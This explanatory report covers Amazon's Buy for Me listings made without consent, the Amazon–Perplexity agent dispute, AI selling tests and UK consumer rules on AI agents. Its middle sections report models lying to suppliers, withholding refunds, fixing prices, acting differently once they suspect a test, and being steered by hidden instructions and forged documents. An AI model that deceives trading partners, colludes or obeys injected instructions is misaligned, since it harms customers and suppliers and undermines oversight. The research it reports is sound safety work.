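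Orders for sold-out goods are easy to explain, because Amazon's copy can go out of date between refreshes. Orders for deleted goods are harder to explain, since the agent should have been unable to add them to the shop's basket. Perhaps the shop's software still accepted orders at an old web address. Orders for goods that a shop never sold suggest that Amazon's software had put the wrong name or picture on a page, so the agent ordered something other than what the customer saw.

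Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York who sells paper goods, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, open only to retailers who have supplied tax exemption certificates. She said she was able to buy a wholesale product through Buy for Me anyway. She worried that if ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe sales tax she had not collected, and her retail customers would learn what shops pay her. It is not known how Buy for Me came to offer the product, but the case is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it collects information from public websites.

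After Amazon told Chua that it had taken her listings down, she still found incomplete pages with jumbled titles and descriptions made of search terms from her original listings. She feared that these pages would draw searchers away from her own site.

### How the practice came to light

Mistakes and odd email addresses exposed the listings. Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, had received about 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had filled some of them without realizing where they came from. She found out from a video that Chua posted on Instagram on 28 December, then searched for her brand and found 4,000 of its products on Amazon. Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, noticed the strange addresses around Christmas but did not mind at first because she was getting customers. Buyers then began to complain that Amazon's listings did not match what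 she sold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026).

Shops had little reason to investigate orders that went smoothly. If the agent had entered the customer's own email address, only incorrect orders would have alerted shops, and a more accurate system would have eliminated those too. The shops still would not have consented, but few would have known about the listings.

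Chua set up a survey for businesses that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent, and it had 145 responses by 6 January 2026. The same day, SiliconANGLE reported that more than 180 small businesses had contacted her, some of which may not have filled in the survey.

Neither number gives a rate. The 180 businesses are about one in 2,200 of the more than 400,000 merchants Amazon reported in Shop Direct in March, but most of the others had probably never heard of Chua or thought to search for themselves on Amazon. Owners pleased with the extra sales had no reason to write to her. Nobody seems to have checked the responses, and they do not show how many of the businesses had received a wrong order.

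Amazon's own figure is a better clue to how many shops it listed without asking them. It gave the number as 400,000 merchants on the day it announced that they could start sending in their catalogs through outside data services. Most are unlikely to have supplied their data that way already, so Amazon had probably listed hundreds of thousands of shops on its own initiative.

Amazon could largely answer how often the pages were wrong by publishing the share of Buy for Me orders that shops cancelled. Outsiders could compare a random sample of the pages with the shops' own sites.

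### Opting out and opting in

Amazon defended the programs, saying they help customers find goods it does not stock and bring small businesses new customers and extra sales. It said feedback had been positive and that it would promptly remove the products of any business that emailed to opt out. When EcommerceBytes, a trade publication, asked whether Chua's listings had been inaccurate, Amazon sent the same general statement.

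The retailers wanted Amazon to ask before listing anything. Moon said the arrangement should be "opt-in versus opt-out" and did not want people to associate her brand with Amazon. Many independent labels forbid shops to resell their goods on Amazon. One that supplies Mochi Kids contacted Stewart after finding its products there, and she had to assure the label that she had not listed them.

At the launch, Amazon said that brands "have the choice if they want to participate". But a shop cannot opt out of a program it does not know about, and Chua learned of Buy for Me from her orders. The Artisans Cooperative's *Amazon’s Buy for Me feature* gave members a draft opt-out email, which helped those who had read about the issue.

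The benefit to the shops is also "not clear", according to the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas, quoted in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). In March, Amazon said that it had referred customers to products on other sites "millions of times". If that means fewer than ten million visits, spread over 100 million products, at least nine in ten products had brought their shop no visitors through the link. The briefing also reports that Amazon cannot tell whether these visits led to purchases.

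If Amazon had to ask first, it would have to persuade each shop, and many would never reply. Under the opt-out rule, Amazon treats that silence as agreement. In the formula for cheap listings, a page costs Amazon close to nothing, but Amazon's calculation leaves out the shop's refund for a sold-out sticker and the hour the shop spends answering a confused customer.

### What Amazon has changed

On 11 March 2026, ten weeks after Chua's video, Amazon began letting merchants connect their catalogs through the data services Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce, which update prices and stock automatically. Amanda Doerr, Amazon's vice president for core shopping, said this would give the company complete data from merchants, so it wouldn't have to collect public data from the internet. Amazon may have planned the change before the complaints. The change should reduce wrong prices and listings of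 sold-out goods, but only for shops that join.

In November 2026 Amazon added a free portal, the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace. According to Amazon's announcement, as reported in *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026), merchants can use it to confirm that they own a website, share a catalog, see which products are live, and leave at any time. This is better than sending an email and searching Amazon for leftover listings.

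Neither change required Amazon to ask shops first. The program also grew quickly after the complaints. In January, Buy for Me offered more than 500,000 products, according to reports, and by March Amazon put the number at tens of millions.

Other companies use the same default. *Agentic commerce defaults* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that Google told merchants on Shopify in September that it would automatically include their eligible products in the checkout of its AI services unless they opted out. Previously, that checkout had been open only to merchants who applied.

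Chua consulted an intellectual property lawyer in January. No lawsuit over Buy for Me seems to have become public since then, and reports of the complaints mention no regulatory investigation.

### Misleading pages without a dishonest seller

Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted anyone to order a sticker thinking it was a pair of pants. It earns no commission on such an order and risks annoying the customer. But an automated system can mislead many people even if its owner is honest. At a hypothetical rate of one wrong picture per thousand pages, 100 million products would produce 100,000 misleading pages.

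American law on deception could cover such a page, because the test is whether the page was likely to mislead buyers, whatever the company intended. Amazon also published the pages itself, so the FTC would not need to argue, as it did against Rytr, that the company supplied others with the means to deceive. The FTC would still have to find that the errors were common or serious enough to justify a case, and each buyer's loss is small and usually refunded.

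Unlike the operator of a ghost store, Amazon is easy to find and could pay any fine or refund. Even so, most of the burden fell on the shops. A customer who ordered pants and received a sticker would have had to complain to Chua, who had never shown customers a picture of pants. A chargeback would presumably also fall on the shop, because the agent enters the customer's card details at the shop's own checkout. Chris Jones of the payments consultancy PSE Consulting told BusinessCloud that buyers need to know whom they have bought from and who will fix a problem. Amazon now shows the merchant's name on these listings, so buyers can see where to complain, but they can't tell from the name whether the shop or Amazon made the mistake.

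### Amazon's objection to other companies' agents

While Amazon's agent was shopping on other sites, Amazon was trying to keep other companies' agents off its own. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company not to let its AI products use the store. Perplexity declined to add the label that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet's assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity had acted "without prior notice to Amazon and without authorisation", much the same complaint that the small retailers could have made about Amazon a month later.

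The two cases differ in some ways that favor Amazon. Its agent left a recognizable email address, while Comet's assistant did not identify itself. Amazon also removes shops that object, while Perplexity continued after Amazon had refused. But Amazon says outside agents should "respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part, and a shop that has deliberately stayed off Amazon for ten years has arguably decided not to.

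Amazon has not changed its position. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, a Meta AI assistant that can shop for its users, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify welcomed the same assistant (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*).

Amazon lost ground in court in August, when the appeals court lifted the order against Perplexity. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions that the user's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court treated the user as the person gaining access because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon asked the full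 court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported, but it did not succeed.

The lawsuit continues in the lower court, because the ruling only concerned a temporary order. The judges also left open claims based on contract or on other kinds of wrongdoing. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out in comments on the same article that courts may now examine exactly what an agent's provider does, and that at some undefined point the provider will become the one acting.

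Buy for Me may be closer to that point than Comet. Amazon places the order itself, and the agent runs on Amazon's cloud service, so Amazon's servers presumably contact the shop directly. A shop that had told Amazon to stay away could argue that Amazon, not the customer, had gained access without permission. But the federal hacking law requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which is a lot for a shop that has received 16 orders. The court might also decide that a website open to every shopper is open to Amazon's agent too.

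## What AI agents did when they sold things in tests

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents a shop, some money and an instruction to make a profit, and have recorded what they did. Unlike Amazon's Buy for Me agent, which placed orders, these agents had to win sales. The researchers have the agents' instructions, their emails and often the reasoning they wrote before acting, whereas outsiders can only infer how the seller of the dresser whose listing had an AI refusal in its title worked.

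### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is the best-known of these tests and comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. It gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, moves deliveries into the machine, sets prices and answers refund requests. How much simulated customers buy depends on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some simulated suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, and a reliable one may go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and it ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

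The instructions include the sentence "Your primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance" and say the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Neither statement calls for deception, but a refund lowers the balance, and treating customers fairly does not count toward the score.

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its test year with about $8,017, a record at the time. According to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., it offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to send it. The unofficial site Claude World reported that the model's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. If that meant between $200 and $900, the savings were 2% to 11% of the final balance, so avoiding refunds does not account for the record.

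Later models treated customers badly in a different way. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in July, ignored complaints that deserved a refund, which is unfair to customers but is not a false statement. The site reported that the model did not promise refunds and then withhold them.

### False quotes to suppliers

The agents told most of their outright lies to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes tests of three newer models. Each model ran a vending machine alone six times, and then they competed in four games. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

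Opus 5.5 lied by this standard. In one run it cut the prices it had paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

The table gives the results for these three models and for Opus 5.

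| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |

GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds, and its notes to itself included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

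GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515, more than any other model in the table, and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie, so lying was apparently not necessary for success. The balances are too noisy for a finer comparison. Opus 5's average, for example, had a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is more than the gap between it and Grok 4.7.

In the newest results, from November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 ordered quantities too small to get wholesale prices and paid 40% more than others for the same goods.

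Running such an agent for a simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, at least ten thousand times the one cent that the cost formula assumes for a bulk listing. But the agent does work that otherwise needs a person, such as bargaining and handling complaints. That might be worth the money to a dishonest seller with a hundred shops, while one with a hundred thousand listings would still use a script.

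### Price agreements between agents

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Most countries ban human competitors from agreeing on minimum prices because such agreements make customers pay more.

In the July games, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Syzov, 2026) reports that all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight.

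Such agreements are unstable because an agent can earn more by undercutting the others. In an invented example, customers buy 60 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 20 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, or $13 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 60 at a profit of 64 cents and earns $38.40 a day until the others respond. In the test, Opus 5 responded to a price cut by matching it, and GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the "management" to fine or disqualify Opus 5. TechFeed reported that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After abandoning one deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week, while both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi.

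Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered a rival bulk discounts if the rival followed its retail prices. This arrangement might last longer than a promise to follow those prices, because Opus 5 could withhold the discounts if the rival lowered its prices.

How often agents collude appears to depend on the model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a price agreement in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to the news summary site NeuronFeed. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude.

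Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in its reasoning and rejected it every time. Anthropic can apparently reduce collusion from one model to the next, though Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

The management address in the Arena answered every message with a note that action might or might not follow, and it never intervened, so the chance of a penalty, f, in the formula for cheap listings was zero. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, but when it did, it clearly understood what it was doing, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

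### Real shops, where the seller lost

The results with real customers were almost the reverse. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), were much like those in the simulation: "Your task is to generate profits". They also included a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

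In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI agent nicknamed Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and for a time it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools and opened shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it made legal errors. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly and lack business sense.

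An AI agent running a machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom did worse, finishing more than $1,000 in the red. Nearly 70 journalists talked to it in a shared chat channel and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They first convinced it to embrace its "communist roots", and later produced fake notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them away.

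In this case buyers deceived the seller's agent, and they needed no technical skill to do it. The forged board notes worked for the same reason that a false quote worked on the simulated supplier, because the agent had no reliable way to check a document typed into a chat. A business that lets such an agent deal with the public could lose a lot of stock before anyone notices. Sellers therefore have a reason to limit what an agent may decide, even if they don't care whether it is honest with customers.

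It is harder to explain why similar instructions produced a generous shopkeeper in the office and a stingy one in the simulation. Sonnet 3.7 is a much older model than Opus 4.6, and the customers probably matter too. A simulated customer sends a complaint by email, whereas a journalist can argue for an hour, try a new story and bring in colleagues. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful to the person they are talking to, which may make them more likely to give in when people in a chat channel ask for free wine.

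Newer agents have also struggled to run real shops. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) summarized a reporter's visit to a shop that Andon Labs had handed to an AI. The shop had no customers and was losing money.

The latest test with real money is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December. Three models each started five online businesses that they had devised themselves, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the agents had a bank account, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, but no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours.

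| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent little, including $65 per business on advertising. Fable 5.2 lost more, but it was almost the only one that found customers, including buyers of funeral programs. Most human founders would also have lost money after only three days. Still, the results limit how far we can trust predictions of thousands of AI-run shops opening in minutes. The agents could open shops without human help, but like the operators of ghost stores, they had to pay for advertising before anybody came.

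The rules on refunds and messages also make it hard to use this test as evidence about dishonesty. The agent was not allowed to write to strangers, so it could not spam them, and its $1,000 budget left little room for a large fraud. An operator with bad intentions would drop those rules.

### Training a model on what sells

Vending machines sell standard goods, so an agent has almost nothing to write about a can of cola. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how a sales goal changes the text that a model writes. The title refers to Moloch, a name some writers use for competition that makes everybody worse off. El and Zou, both at Stanford University, trained language models in a simulated market.

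1. A model reads the description of a real product and writes sales pitches for it.
2. Simulated customers, played by another language model, compare competing pitches, give their reasons and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model on the pitches that won. In one variant, the model also learns to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.
4. A separate language model checks the pitches for claims that the product description does not support.

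After training, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. If these are relative increases, a model that made 1,000 sales and wrote 100 deceptive pitches before training would make 1,063 sales and write 114 deceptive pitches afterwards. Deception rose even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

The training rewarded winning pitches, not lying itself, but an exaggerated claim sometimes helps a pitch win. A model that copies the winners therefore learns to exaggerate as well as to write well. For example, it learns to mention a water bottle's steel body if that detail wins, and to call the bottle unbreakable if that claim wins, because the score depends only on whether the pitch wins.

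The same mechanism could work without any training. A seller can have a model write ten versions of a page, show each to some visitors and let software keep the version that sells best. If one of the ten contains a false claim that appeals to buyers, the software will tend to keep that version. No one has to write or approve the claim, or even know it is there.

The customers in the experiment could not return anything or leave a one-star review. In a real shop, some exaggerations would lead to refunds, and a model trained on sales after refunds would learn to avoid those exaggerations. This works only for claims that buyers can check at home. They will notice if an "unbreakable" bottle breaks, but they cannot tell whether a retiring craftsman really made it. Such training might therefore lead a model to make fewer false claims about the goods and tell more false stories about the seller,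 as ghost stores already do.

The models in the experiment were also much smaller than current commercial models, and language models played both the customers and the judge, so the exact percentages may not hold in a real shop. The same pattern appeared in a simulated election, where a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on simulated social media, where a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Of the three settings, sales showed the smallest rise in deceptive text.

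### Selling to shopping agents

Sellers may soon have to persuade software instead of people. To study this, Microsoft built a simulated market with AI agents on both sides, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Customers' agents search for a business, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then pay. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know which business would have suited each customer best.

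Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to finding that business. But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, and answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Agents routinely answer within seconds at any hour, which human sellers would struggle to do, so honest sellers would have to run agents just to be considered.

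The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with false credentials, claims of popularity and hidden instructions that told the agent whom to pay. The results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while hidden instructions could make OpenAI's GPT-4o send all its payments to the dishonest business. Both models are old, and newer ones may resist better. But customers usually do not choose a shopping agent for its resistance to manipulation, and would have trouble finding out how well an agent resists it.

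For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers at Columbia and Yale built a mock online shop and changed one thing at a time, such as a product's position, price, rating or label, to see how an AI shopping agent's choice changed. A product's position on the page made a large difference, but the best positions varied from model to model. Agents avoided products labeled "sponsored" and favored those the shop endorsed. They also tended to choose a few products and ignore the rest, and a model update could change which products those were.

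The most important result for sellers was that simple changes to a product's description won a significantly larger share of purchases. An agent working for the seller rewrote the description to fit what the customer had asked for. Such changes can be truthful. For example, "suitable for small kitchens" helps a customer who has one, provided the product is in fact small.

A seller could also combine this with the method that El and Zou used. With human customers, a seller has to wait for sales to learn which wording works. To persuade a shopping agent, a seller can run the same model privately, test thousands of descriptions on it for a few dollars, and publish the one it picks most often. That wording should then work on every customer who uses the model, until an update changes which descriptions it picks. If the wording includes a false claim, the claim would reach all of those customers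 at once. None of the tests has measured this directly, but each part of the process exists.

AI agents have also negotiated, bought and sold for real people on a small scale. PYMNTS reported that they did so in Project Deal, an internal marketplace that Anthropic created and modeled on Craigslist.

### Deception that a person did not choose

In two of the market cases, people chose to deceive customers. The Singapore businesses paid for fake reviews, and the operators of ghost stores invented owners and closing-down sales. Amazon's Buy for Me produced misleading pages by mistake. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs asked the model to make a profit, and it came up with false quotes as a way to do that without being told to. El and Zou's models became more deceptive even though their instructions told them not to deceive.

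"Make as much money as you can from this shop" is an ordinary instruction from an owner. When the owner gives it to a human manager, the unspoken condition is that the manager will not lie to suppliers or withhold refunds. A manager who does either can be fired or taken to court. The tests suggest that some models do not apply this condition reliably, although a person chose the goal in each test, and perhaps anyone who tells software to care only about money should expect trouble.

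Financial pressure may make agents behave worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt because the agents failed to coordinate their supplies. Financial distress changed which tools the agents used to recover the money, often towards harmful ones such as activities on the dark web. The experiment provided those tools, so it shows that agents will accept harmful options when offered them, but not that they would seek them out. The finding still matters because all 15 real businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, and agents may behave worst when owners give them failing shops.

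The tests give less evidence of harm to customers than headlines about "ruthless" models suggest. In Vending-Bench, the false statements mostly harmed suppliers and rival agents, while customers suffered from withheld refunds and higher prices. Some of the hard bargaining was not misconduct. When a rival ran out of a product, Opus 4.6 raised its own price by 75%, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Many human shopkeepers would do the same. No published test has yet let a strong agent write its own listings for real buyers with profit as its only goal and no rules about honesty, and for good reason, since any deception would harm those buyers.

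### Whether the agents knew it was a test

One objection to all the simulated results is that the agents may have treated the test as a game. People bluff at poker without becoming dishonest. Opus 4.6 showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to an Andon Labs slide from a 2026 conference, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026).

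Fable 5.2 went further and recalled the research paper behind the test, 新智元 reported. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was part of the test. It was partly right, because Andon Labs says openly that suppliers may cheat and customers may demand refunds. But suspicion made it timid, which cost it money. Knowing it was in a test gave Fable 5 an excuse but made Fable 5.2 cautious, so an agent that recognizes a test can look worse or better than it would be in a real shop.

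Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says it is not reassuring that an agent knows it is in a simulation. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. An agent that misjudges its situation might cheat a real customer, believing the customer does not exist. Anthropic's results seem to conflict with those of Andon Labs. In July, five days before Andon Labs published, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. TechFeed suggested that both may be correct, because Anthropic measured conduct in its standard audits and Andon Labs measured it in a contest for money.

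The researchers also told the agents to do whatever it took to win. In one set of Arena games with Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened to shut down the agents that earned least, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's own safety testing. Few shop owners give instructions like that. A company whose business is AI agents and their failures also benefits from memorable results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that a simulation does not prove how the model would behave in a live business.

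Harsh instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models given the same instructions behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Opus 5.5 refused to collude about thirty times, while Opus 5 colluded in every game. The agent running the office shop had almost the same profit goal as the agents in the simulation, but it gave the stock away.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model with the original instructions, with an added sentence that forbids false statements, and with a truthful statement that real people are on the other end. If one sentence removed most of the lies, sellers and toolmakers would have a simple remedy, though El and Zou's result suggests that it may fail once a model has learned from its own sales. The last condition is better tested in real shops. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with more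 than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, and its staff monitored the agents for deception and attempts to scam customers, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Comparing the rate of unpaid refunds from machines like these with the same model's simulated rate would be more informative about selling agents than running the simulation for another year.

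## British rules on fake reviews and on businesses that use AI agents

In a simulation, an AI agent withheld a refund. A British business that used the same agent with real customers would be responsible for such conduct under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act's consumer rules, published guidance in March 2026 on how they apply to businesses that use AI agents.

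### What the Act bans

The Act lists 32 commercial practices that are always unfair, so the CMA can act against them without showing that they changed anyone's decision to buy. The ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025 and covers everyone involved in the fake review trade.

| Who | What the Act prohibits |
|---|---|
| Sellers and reviewers | Submitting a fake review, or commissioning somebody else to write or submit one |
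| Sites and shops that publish reviews | Presenting reviews misleadingly, for example by hiding the bad ones, or failing to take reasonable steps against fakes |
| Brokers, marketing firms and others who serve sellers | Offering to arrange fake reviews or misleading presentation, or to make either easier |

Under the Act, a review is fake if it claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. The Act covers reviews created by any means, including those written by a language model. An honest review that a chatbot has tidied up remains legal. The Act also bans reviews that hide a reward, which would cover those arranged in Facebook groups where Amazon sellers refunded the price in return for five stars. Unlike the American rule, the British ban applies to businesses that buy fake reviews even if they didn't know the reviews were fake.

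Several other practices on the list closely match what ghost stores do, including falsely claiming to be about to close down, inventing a deadline to rush the buyer, and giving a false impression that after-sales service is available in a particular country. A shop that falsely claims to be closing down breaks the Act whether a person or a machine made up the claim.

### What review sites must do

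A business that publishes reviews must take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to keep fakes out and remove those that get through. In its guidance on the ban, *Fake reviews* (2025), the CMA expects publishers to have a public policy against fakes, assess the risk on their own sites, detect and investigate suspicious reviews, sanction the people behind fakes, and regularly check whether these measures work.

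The automated checks on the CMA's list mostly examine behavior. They flag reviews by different people from the same internet address, sudden bursts of very high or low ratings, and networks of people who review the same products, the pattern that exposed Amazon sellers in the study by He and colleagues. None of these checks depends on recognizing AI-written text.

The CMA also asks publishers to consider keeping a suspicious review out of the overall rating while they investigate it, and to correct AI-written summaries once they find fakes. Zhai and Ching found evidence that such summaries give fakes extra weight, so a site that deleted the fakes but kept the old summary would go on misleading its customers.

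A shop that displays ratings collected by another site remains responsible for them. It may rely on the other site's checks only if it has looked into them and found reasonable grounds for confidence.

### Fines without a court

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, whether a business has broken consumer law. It can order the business to change its practices and compensate customers, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For Pasta Evangelists, a food company with a turnover of £33.2 million in 2024, the maximum fine would be about £3.3 million. The CMA can also fine a business up to 5% of turnover for breaking a promise made to it.

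Before it had these powers, the CMA relied on negotiation, which was slow. It opened an investigation into misleading online reviews in May 2020, according to its case page *Online reviews*, but did not obtain formal commitments from Google until January 2025 and from Amazon until that June. Google agreed to penalize British businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, as well as the people who write them (Silicon UK's *CMA Secures Google Commitment To Tackle Fake Reviews*).

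Amazon's commitments cover fake reviews and "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches one product's good reviews to another. Lewis Silkin's *Amazon gives undertakings to CMA on fake and misleading reviews* (2025) reports that Amazon committed to detecting and removing both quickly. Amazon also accepted performance targets, deadlines for investigating reports, and measures such as giving suspicious reviews less weight and visibility, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority accepts Amazon’s commitments to tackle fake reviews*.

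There is no good evidence that the commitments reduced fake reviews. Neither the CMA nor the two companies seem to have published counts of fakes from before and after. Amazon's totals of blocked reviews don't show whether fakes fell, because they leave out the ones that got through. Osborne's October 2026 report suggests that the trade in fake reviews was continuing, but it is about Canada.

In *Fake and misleading reviews*, a press release from March 2026, the CMA reported checking more than 100 publishers of reviews and sending advisory letters to 54 of them, of which 90% (about 49) made changes. Those changes could help reduce fake reviews, but a change could also be just a new paragraph on a help page. Repeating the Which? experiment with a fictitious company every year would measure the effect directly.

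### The cases open in October 2026

*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the official who heads consumer protection at the CMA, reports 20 investigations in the first 18 months of the new powers. Since April 2026 the CMA had opened six of them, settled seven, imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered businesses to pay customers over £2.3 million. None of the fines concerned reviews, because all five review investigations were still open.

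| Business | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader, a site for car sales, and Feefo, which moderated its reviews | Whether one-star reviews were left out of the published reviews and ratings |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Just Eat, a food delivery service | Whether its rating system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' stars |
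| Pasta Evangelists | Whether it offered discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing this |

Autotrader and Feefo count as separate cases. The CMA has not concluded that any of the five broke the law. It had expected to give an update in September, but in October Cochrane promised one "in the coming months". The CMA had already settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. Pricing cases are probably easier because anyone can see a compulsory fee appear late on the screen, whereas a review case may require a company's internal messages.

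The CMA didn't mention AI-written reviews in its account of the five cases, but it warned shoppers about them in the same press release. It advised shoppers to be suspicious of reviews that seem too slick, and said that a three- or four-star review is unlikely to be fake. The experiment by Meng and colleagues gives little reason to trust the advice about slick reviews, and a model can write a four-star review as easily as a five-star one.

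### The guidance on AI agents

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance created no new law, but it sets out what businesses should do to comply.

Before buying or launching an agent, a business should consider how it could affect customers and what data and instructions the agent needs to respect their rights. The business should test the agent and fix any problems the tests reveal. If another company supplies the agent, the business has to check that the supplier has done this work, and may break the law by failing to check.

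A business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. A shopper disputing a refund with an AI would presumably want to know, while one reading a table's dimensions may not care whether AI wrote them. The business also must not exaggerate what the AI does.

Once the agent is running, someone with suitable experience should regularly check what it tells customers and how it decides refunds. The business should correct mistakes quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent ignores a shop's extended returns period, and the business should then change the agent's instructions or the steps it follows.

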